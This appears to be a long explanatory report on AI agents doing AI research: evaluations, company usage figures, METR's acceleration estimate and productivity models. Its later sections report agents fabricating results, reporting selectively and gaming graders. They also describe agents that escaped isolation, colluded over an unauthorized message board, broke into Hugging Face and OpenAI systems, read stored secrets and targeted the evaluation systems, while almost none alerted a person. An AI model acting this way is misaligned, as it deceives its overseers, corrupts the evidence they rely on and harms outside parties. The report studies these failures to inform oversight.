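Zhang and colleagues had three coding agents write papers in 13 areas of computer science, such as computer vision and operating systems, with very little guidance. The agents chose their own questions within each area. Each agent wrote three papers per area, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which sees only the paper, reviewed them first. The three agents then reviewed every paper again with access to the code and logs.

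| Agent | Score from paper alone (of 10) | Score with code and logs (of 10) | Papers with too little evidence | Papers that departed from their plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 26% | 18% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 82% | 33% |

When the tool saw only the paper, Claude Code scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR, which the tool gave 5.42. Every agent scored lower when the code and logs were reviewed too. Some of the problems were fabricated results, especially in Kimi Code's papers, but many came from poor planning. Kimi Code planned an average of 13 experiments per paper, more than it could carry out. Codex planned about six and often described its work as a pilot study, so its claims were honest but had little evidence behind them.

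When Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on faster GPUs, its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, so more computing power evidently didn't lead to better experiments. This is consistent with the unspent budgets in the shadow evaluations and gives reason to doubt that extra resources alone would have made those projects succeed.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference. Experts contributed less to that conclusion than to the two shadow evaluations. Two of the study's authors examined each paper, mainly to check whether its results and references were genuine. They left novelty to the AI reviewers, and no outside specialist graded the papers.

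### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two projects are a very small sample. Before the experiment, twelve coauthors forecast the chance that an agent would earn a "weak accept" or better, and their median was 30%. If that forecast was right and the projects were independent, both would fail 49% of the time, so two rejections are only weak evidence against the forecast. The detailed reviews are more informative than the number of rejections. Neither paper was close to the standard, and the same mistakes appeared in both projects and in earlier trial runs.

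The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions, and were coauthors of the study. They could have marked down an agent for using a different method from theirs. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the Personas paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which suggests that Africa was comparing the two. But the main criticisms don't depend on preferring another method. Anyone can check whether a word count is a circular measure, and the AI reviewer, which had no information about the human papers, raised the same concern. Kirgis and colleagues have also released the reviews, but they have withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for one project because the human paper is still unpublished.

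The researchers' own views could have influenced how they designed the study and interpreted its results. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team recruited coauthors who disagreed, recorded their predictions in advance and reported disputes about the findings. For later evaluations, Kapoor and Narayanan want people with opposing views on the core team.

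A better scaffold might also have helped. Nature's news story about the study, reprinted in Chinese in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), includes the objection that tighter controls on the agent would have solved some of the problems. Before the experiment, three of the twelve coauthors thought a stronger scaffold could rescue a failed run, and eight thought it might. A bug forced the scaffold, OpenClaw, to restart the session 14 times in the TabPFN project and five times in Personas, and the agent lost some of its memory of the project each time.

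Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending nearly all of the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. By the time it began to scale up a possible solution, it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It did find a real dataset whose contents had shifted, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The repeated failures make it less likely that OpenClaw was the main cause, but a scaffold that manages budgets and forces an agent to start over might still prevent them.

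Designing such a scaffold also takes judgment. After the trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to study the logs and improve the instructions. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, which was similar to the mistakes it was supposed to correct in the agents.

### Evidence from newer models

Models have improved since the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, although Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. For now, the closest test of newer models comes from other sciences. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas that would extend the scientists' own papers. Their ideas became 15 projects in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics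 and scientific machine learning. About half are exploratory, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

The scientists also set the conditions a good paper had to meet, and the agents could read them. Nine agents, including ones running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each attempted all 15 projects with no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the evaluators restarted it, up to five times, until it judged its work complete. None of the 135 papers met every condition. In the logs, agents approved their own work too easily, failed to backtrack and narrowed the task, much as in the shadow evaluations.

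The result of 0 out of 135 may make the agents look worse than they are, because a paper passes only if it satisfies every item. An agent with a 95% chance on each of 20 independent items would satisfy all of them only 36% of the time. But 114 of the 135 papers broke at least one basic honesty rule, for example by claiming work that the agent had not done. GPT-6 Astra met all the honesty rules in 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4, while the other six agents never did. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers instead of the scientists, so its lead could partly reflect leniency toward its own work.

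These figures also make it risky to generalize from the honest reporting in the two shadow evaluations. Opus 4.8 reported its results faithfully in those evaluations, where it was told to double-check its subagents, but in *Into the Unknown* it was among the agents that never met all the honesty rules.

Work on machine learning suggests something similar. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a much larger experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People chose the topics and budgets, and the agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The agents reliably checked results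 when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) likewise reports that the research was rigorous but still needed human guidance.

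## Records of agent use inside AI companies

The studies described so far gave agents tasks chosen for a test. AI companies also record the ordinary work their staff delegate to agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic published figures from these records in 2026. The records are closer to daily research than any benchmark is, but they cover only the work that staff chose to delegate, and the companies decided which figures to publish.

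### Agent use at OpenAI

In mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of the research staff, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, the agents' total was below the human total. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher for October. The median researcher's daily use, at OpenAI's customer prices, rose from just over $600 in August to $2,400 in October.

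An average of 5.7 agent-workdays is nearly 46 hours of work. A researcher who spent an hour a day reading the agents' logs would have about 80 seconds to review each hour of that work.

Running time is a poor measure of results, since an agent stuck in a loop all night adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but that is also hard to interpret because OpenAI's supply of computing power had grown too. A drop in requests for help is a better sign that agents are useful. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel fell as well, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers would presumably have gone back to their colleagues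 if the agents' fixes hadn't worked.

Every category of work grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text that agents produced. This measure probably understates planning because plans are shorter than programs. For example, a one-page plan that decides a team's work for a month counts for less than a routine data-cleaning script.

### What OpenAI counts as a success

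OpenAI had another agent classify the sessions to find out whether agents finish what researchers ask of them. The classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent doing the task had succeeded. The September figures leave out sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine.

Excluding tasks with no clear outcome could change the reported success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, of which 32 succeed, 38 fail and 30 have no clear outcome. The reported success rate is 32 out of 70, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on how many of the 30 unclear tasks succeeded. Those tasks probably include much of the work that needs judgment, such as interpreting results, because such work seldom ends with a program that either runs or doesn't.

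OpenAI published a second account in November. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46%. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The condition that nobody stepped in matters because, according to the September account, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-word answer to a question or a rescue from a hopeless approach, and the published figure doesn't separate the two. The difference is important for supervision because a researcher who can answer questions from ten agents at once can't rescue that many at once.

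Researchers also changed what they delegated during the year, so the improvement could come from better agents or from better choices about what to give them, as The Rundown AI points out. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of difficult coding tasks throughout the year. If monitoring makes up a tenth of the delegated work and difficult coding the rest, the overall success rate is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 25% = 30.5%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and monitoring grows to two-fifths, the rate rises to 47%, even though the agents have not improved.

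The figures could instead understate the agents' progress. OpenAI says that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks, and the tasks within each time range may also have become harder. Giving every new model the same sample of old tasks would separate changes in the agents' ability from changes in the tasks.

### Good at monitoring, poor at serving code

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* that in October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved complex inference code. Inference code runs a finished model and serves its answers to users. It has to be correct and fast on many machines at once and fit into a large existing system.

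A 25% success rate is evidence against calling agents superhuman at engineering in general. Writing inference code is engineering, and most of it is easy to check because the answers are either right or wrong and the speed is measurable. OpenAI did not publish a human success rate, but it sorts tasks by how long a person would need to complete them, which implies a comparison with someone who finishes the task.

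The figure is surprising next to RE-Bench, where even the agents of 2024 wrote a faster GPU program than any of nine experts. One reason may be that the RE-Bench program stood alone and came with a score, so an agent could make dozens of attempts and keep the best. A change to a company's serving system has to work with code that many other people wrote, and it fails if it breaks something elsewhere, even if it is fast. The description "superhuman at self-contained, scored engineering" would fit both results.

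The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", meaning plentiful but careless AI output. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas. In a separate survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months with the best agents. Staff evidently value agents highly despite the complaints, although the trade was hypothetical.

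### Anthropic's account of its own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals, in engineering as well as research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

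Anthropic tests every new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Mythos Preview's result is superhuman on this task, but the task is the same kind as those in RE-Bench.

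Evidence from real sessions is less clear-cut. On the most open-ended coding problems, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, 50 percentage points higher than six months before. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines with very little explanation, and Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

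The 76% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46% because at Anthropic, another copy of Claude judges whether an agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections, and tasks are grouped by how open-ended they are, not by how long they would take. "Open-ended" also has a narrower meaning here than in research. For example, an engineer may not know why jobs are crashing, but it will be clear when the crashes stop.

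#### Picking the next step

Anthropic also tested judgment more directly, using 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026 at which a researcher had taken a detour that sent the work off course. Models saw only the record up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%.

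With 129 cases, the standard error on 64% is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 129), or about 4 percentage points, so the newer model's lead over 50% is unlikely to be due to chance. But Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so a model could score above 50% and still have worse judgment than the researcher. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the test only to compare models with one another. The improvement over time is the more useful result, though a Claude judge may favor the way newer Claude models reason.

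#### How much of the work AI leads

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

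By August, AI led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. AI was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude both researched and rated the tasks, so if it overrates its own contribution, AI's measured share of the work would be too high. Human ratings of a random sample would show how large that error is.

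Staff impressions are weaker evidence. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) warned in its own survey that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few respondents and coarsely worded questions.

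### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The access was unusually broad and included benchmark scores for unreleased models. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

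METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

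The interval covers random variation but not the choice of method. With other reasonable analysis methods, METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

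According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the public models alone could fit a different explanation, with one large jump at Mythos Preview and steady progress before and after it. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation hard to sustain and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who look only at released models could therefore miss an acceleration for months.

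#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks that causes other than AI were probably important in late 2025. There was no controlled experiment, and no company would stop using AI for a year to run one.

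According to Globaia's summary of the findings, the speed-up comes mainly from AI that helps researchers. Agents working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". The assessment is therefore evidence that engineering help can speed up a whole company, but not that agents have the judgment to run one.

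METR also limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score. A company could double its rate of progress on these tasks without its models improving any faster at choosing research questions, and the index would barely reflect the difference.

#### Redactions and the August risk report

Readers cannot check most of the case because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. Mowshowitz infers that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure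 how to combine it.

In its earlier public risk report, for August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

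METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy refers to a factor of two, so publicly describing 1.97 as "not yet" has practical consequences.

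### How far faster coding speeds up research

An eightfold increase in code and a twofold increase in the pace of progress can both be true, because coding is only part of research. Let *s* be the share of time that a project spends on coding, and let *k* be the factor by which agents speed coding up. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

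Under Amdahl's law, the part of a project that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If half of a sixteen-week project is coding and coding becomes eight times faster, the eight weeks of coding shrink to one. The project then takes nine weeks, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other eight weeks would remain, so the project could be at most twice as fast.

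| Share of time spent on coding | Coding eight times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 10 |

In the sixteen-week project, work other than coding used to take half the time and now takes eight of nine weeks, or 89%. OpenAI similarly warns about its own figures that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and limit future progress. If those tasks are mostly choosing and interpreting experiments, better coding agents make human judgment more valuable, at least until agents have good judgment too.

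The formula assumes that a project always needs the same mix of coding and other work. That is a strong assumption, because people change how they work when one task becomes easier. A researcher with eight possible designs might once have spent two days deciding which to build. If agents can build all eight overnight, the researcher can run them and compare the results, using more code in place of some judgment.

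### Experiments in place of judgment

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, used Anthropic's figure of an eightfold increase in code to estimate how much people substitute code for other work. The figure measures how much code people produce, not how fast they write each piece. Under the strict bottleneck, every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. If research could at most double, the amount of code could at most double too. An eightfold increase would be impossible under that assumption, so either people do substitute code for other work or much of the new code contributes nothing.

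Economists use a production function to describe how two inputs combine. The simplest common one, called Cobb-Douglas, gives

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. With β at one half, eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises by √8, or 2.83.

A more general function adds a parameter, σ, which is higher when one kind of work can more easily replace the other. The function reduces to the bottleneck formula above at σ = 0 and to Cobb-Douglas at σ = 1. For each σ, Kwa calculated what would have to be true for code output to rise eightfold.

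| σ | Speed-up in coding, per hour | Time now spent on coding | Researcher's overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people will move their time away from coding, so coding must have become enormously faster to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time on coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa rejects the first row because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time on code. The stability is partly luck, because it is greatest when output grows by a factor of *e*², about 7.4. If output had grown by a factor of 3 or 50, the answer would have depended much more on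 σ.

Kwa then adjusted for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowered the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. The final estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. AI help with other work would raise this figure.

Anthropic makes a less formal version of the same argument. It says most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents can already do much of this. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquired good research taste, people who spent their time choosing research directions could steer far more work than before.

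### Objections to the estimate

Other researchers at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and Kwa lists several ways it could be wrong. One is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's experiment with open-source developers in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI (95% confidence interval). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4, and the productivity estimate falls to about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this, because output per person more than tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

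People also write code they would not have bothered with before. METR staff have generated a diagram of all the dependencies in a project, and rebuilt a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Such work may have some value, but each line is worth far less than a line of essential code. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains has little value, the factor of 8 falls to 2.7. The square root of 2.7 is 1.6, which is below the limit that the strict bottleneck would allow.

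The deeper disagreement is about whether the extra code is worth writing. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, so if they write much more code, it must be worth writing. A critic can accept the same equations but conclude that researchers divide their time poorly, because code is easy to count, writing it with an agent can be fun, and a company may want more product features that do nothing for research. People can also misjudge what helps them. In the 2025 experiment, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they were new to the tools and Anthropic's staff are not.

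One developer who works with agents replied to Kwa that good product ideas were the main shortage. The team could test many more ideas than before, but it found good ones about as often, as we would expect under the strict bottleneck. This example comes from product development, where a test can show that an idea works without showing that anyone wants it. Research has a similar problem whenever the score is a poor guide to what matters.

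#### Computing power as a second limit

Testing eight designs instead of choosing one takes eight times the computing power, so faster researchers do not speed up progress in proportion. Kwa cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up is

labor speed-up^0.55 × increase in compute^0.45.

Without extra compute, a 2.83x labor speed-up makes progress only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress requires a labor speed-up of about 3.5x.

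*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) derives a much higher figure from METR's assessment. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If methods supply 0.6 of each year's progress and compute supplies 0.4, then doubling total progress while compute grows as before requires methods to supply 1.6, or 2.7 times as much. Finding better methods takes labor and experiments, and if these matter equally, researchers must become about 7 (2.7²) times as productive. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9, and perhaps 10 by now, because the easiest discoveries are made first.

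If half of research is non-coding work that can't be replaced, faster coding alone can't produce a labor speed-up of 7. So if METR's estimate and Cotra's model are both about right, agents must already be saving researchers a lot of time outside coding, either by doing some of that work or by letting experiments replace it. But the model is very sensitive to its assumptions. With Greenblatt's exponents, the same doubling implies a labor speed-up of 3.5, and METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which is based on all developers' models, implies a labor speed-up of only 1.8.

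Substitution also depends on how much time and computing power a trial takes. The agents that worked on alignment failures could test everything in thirty-minute runs, but a full-scale training run occupies much of a company's computing power for weeks, so nobody can repeat it eight ways to see which is best.

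## Cases of false results, gamed scores and unsafe actions

Success rates like those OpenAI and Anthropic publish treat all failures the same, but a supervisor also needs to know why an agent failed. Suppose an agent reports that the chatbot from the earlier example now makes 40% fewer confident mistakes. The agent may have copied the figure from the wrong training run. It may have noticed that the scoring program counts only mistakes stated without hedging, and trained the chatbot to hedge. Or the figure may be right, but the agent paid for extra training data with an access key it found in a shared folder.

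Copying the wrong figure is an honest error, and someone can catch it by comparing the report with the logs. Teaching the chatbot to hedge is gaming the score. Comparing the report with the logs wouldn't catch this because the two would match, so the remedy is a better test, or training that doesn't reward the trick. Using the key is an unsafe action. Checking the results wouldn't reveal it, but limiting what the agent can access might have prevented it.

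### False results

In 2025, agents often made up results. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 research topics from workshops at machine learning conferences. Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did the experiments for ten of them and reported results based on invented or placeholder data for eight. When an experiment crashed or a software package was missing, the agent tended to generate plausible numbers and carry on, even when told not to. Human reviewers caught some of the inventions from the paper alone. One pointed out that random sampling should score about 0.5, while the paper reported 0.65. An AI judge that could also read the code caught more.

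The 80% figure from this study is out of date. It describes one old model on ten tasks, and with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. The fabrications are also hard to class as honest errors. According to the study, the agent had learned to prefer output that looks complete, which is closer to gaming.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from one published paper and its code, then looks for an improvement. The agent that writes the code can't run it. Separate software executes each script and saves the results, which makes a crash harder to hide. An AI reviewer gave the system's papers 5.75 on average, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers by earlier systems. But Miyai and colleagues warn of misread results, wrong citations and fabricated descriptions that are hard to detect. They also warn that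 such systems could learn to raise review scores without doing better research.

Some of the improvements the system reports could also be luck, even if the agent fabricated no results, because it revises its method up to 50 times and stops at the first version that beats the original.

#### Do papers match the work behind them?

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed measurement from that year, reexamined the AI judge's verdicts on the 135 papers from *Into the Unknown* to find which honesty rules the agents had broken most often.

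| What the judge checked | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|
| The paper describes what the code does | 52% |
| Numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses what it held fixed | 32% |
| The work follows the method stated in advance | 27% |
| The agent did the work it claims to have done | 26% |
| Comparisons with baselines are honest | 8% |
| The paper doesn't report results selectively | 5% |
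| Nobody typed results directly into the code | 1% |

In typical failures, one paper claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine, and another claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. Lee and colleagues call the papers that failed "not honest". Alfaqeeh and colleagues think most of them had drifted from their own records. The files alone don't show whether an agent forgot or lied.

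Human annotators also tried to trace 211 reported results to their sources and succeeded for 158. The true share of traceable results is lower, because the sample favored numbers that a program had already traced. Another 47 results appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment or quantity, and the remaining six appeared nowhere in them. After adjusting for the sampling, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way rather than missing from the files.

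That estimate may be too high. The files contain so many numbers that 88% of deliberately wrong values also matched one of them, so an invented number would usually have a match. For example, one paper gave 1.57 as a measure of extra computing operations, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step took. Other matches are much less likely to be coincidences. One paper reported the baseline's accuracy of 0.9992 as that of its new method, and another reported a standard deviation as an average error. These look like honest errors, though it would help to know whether the misplaced numbers favor the agent's own method more often than chance would predict.

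The newest agents described their code much more accurately. Their papers misdescribed it in none of the checks for GPT-6 Astra, 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 28% for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 56% to 84% for the other six agents. Because GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It also found the fewest problems in the OpenAI agents' papers, so favoritism probably doesn't explain their lead. But it passed 12 of the 30 papers on honesty, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six, so the ranking of the companies is more reliable than any particular failure rate.

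Some agents also still fabricate results and references. Zhang and colleagues checked their 117 papers by hand and found that 77% of Kimi Code's papers contradicted their own code or logs, and 72% had false references. Some reported baselines that the agent had never run. *Beyond the Text* (2026) lists a related mismatch for auditors to look for, in which a paper names a real dataset but its code generates synthetic data.

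### Gamed scores

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that gamed its score. The agent had to recreate a software package, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. In its reasoning, it had wondered whether there might be a "grading integrity issue", then decided, "We just need solve. Fine." More careful thought would not have prevented this, because the agent had already considered the objection.

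An agent can game a research task simply by choosing which results to report. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents in InnovationEval, the test behind Owen's conclusion that AI can't yet automate AI research, made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. The reported numbers were all real, so a reader who checked them against the logs would have found nothing wrong.

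Measured rates of gaming on research tasks are mostly low. The judge in *Into the Unknown* found selective reporting in 5% of checks and typed-in results in 1%. Monitors in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures flagged 2.4% of attempts. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the shadow evaluations. These figures count different things, and each misses any cheating that the judge or monitor didn't recognize.

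The rate also depends heavily on whether the agent can succeed honestly. ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July 2026. During the incident described below, agents used a message board largely to discuss ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Many research questions have no good answer that an agent can reach within its budget, so a rate measured on solvable tasks could greatly underestimate the rate in open research.

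Instructions and the scaffold also affect how often a model attempts unsafe actions. OpenAI later measured how often a model would try to break into the surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and scaffold of the public ChatGPT product.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym with weaker safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both limits, left messages for one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

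OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spend six days investigating the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also obtained some private data.

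The agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark scored them. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring program, and this interest seemed to be the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model assigned these motives, and the investigators had no time to check them closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

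Many of the agents recognized that the attack was wrong. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part. Others were inconsistent in their caution. One had given the group other people's login credentials but objected when another agent proposed a polite email to the owner of a dataset, because it considered the email manipulative. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

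#### OpenAI's own research computers

Between July 13 and July 19, agents also attacked OpenAI itself and gained full control of a cluster of research computers. According to Axios, they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for other systems. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that the agents were targeting the automated systems that evaluate models, but did not affect the records those systems review. OpenAI says customer data was unaffected. The independent investigation did not cover this part of the incident, so these details come from OpenAI's own account.

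This may be the more serious of the two break-ins for anyone supervising research agents, because an agent that can alter its own evaluation can corrupt the evidence its supervisors use to decide whether to trust it. People also missed early signs. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorized message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

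#### Why one incident can't give a rate

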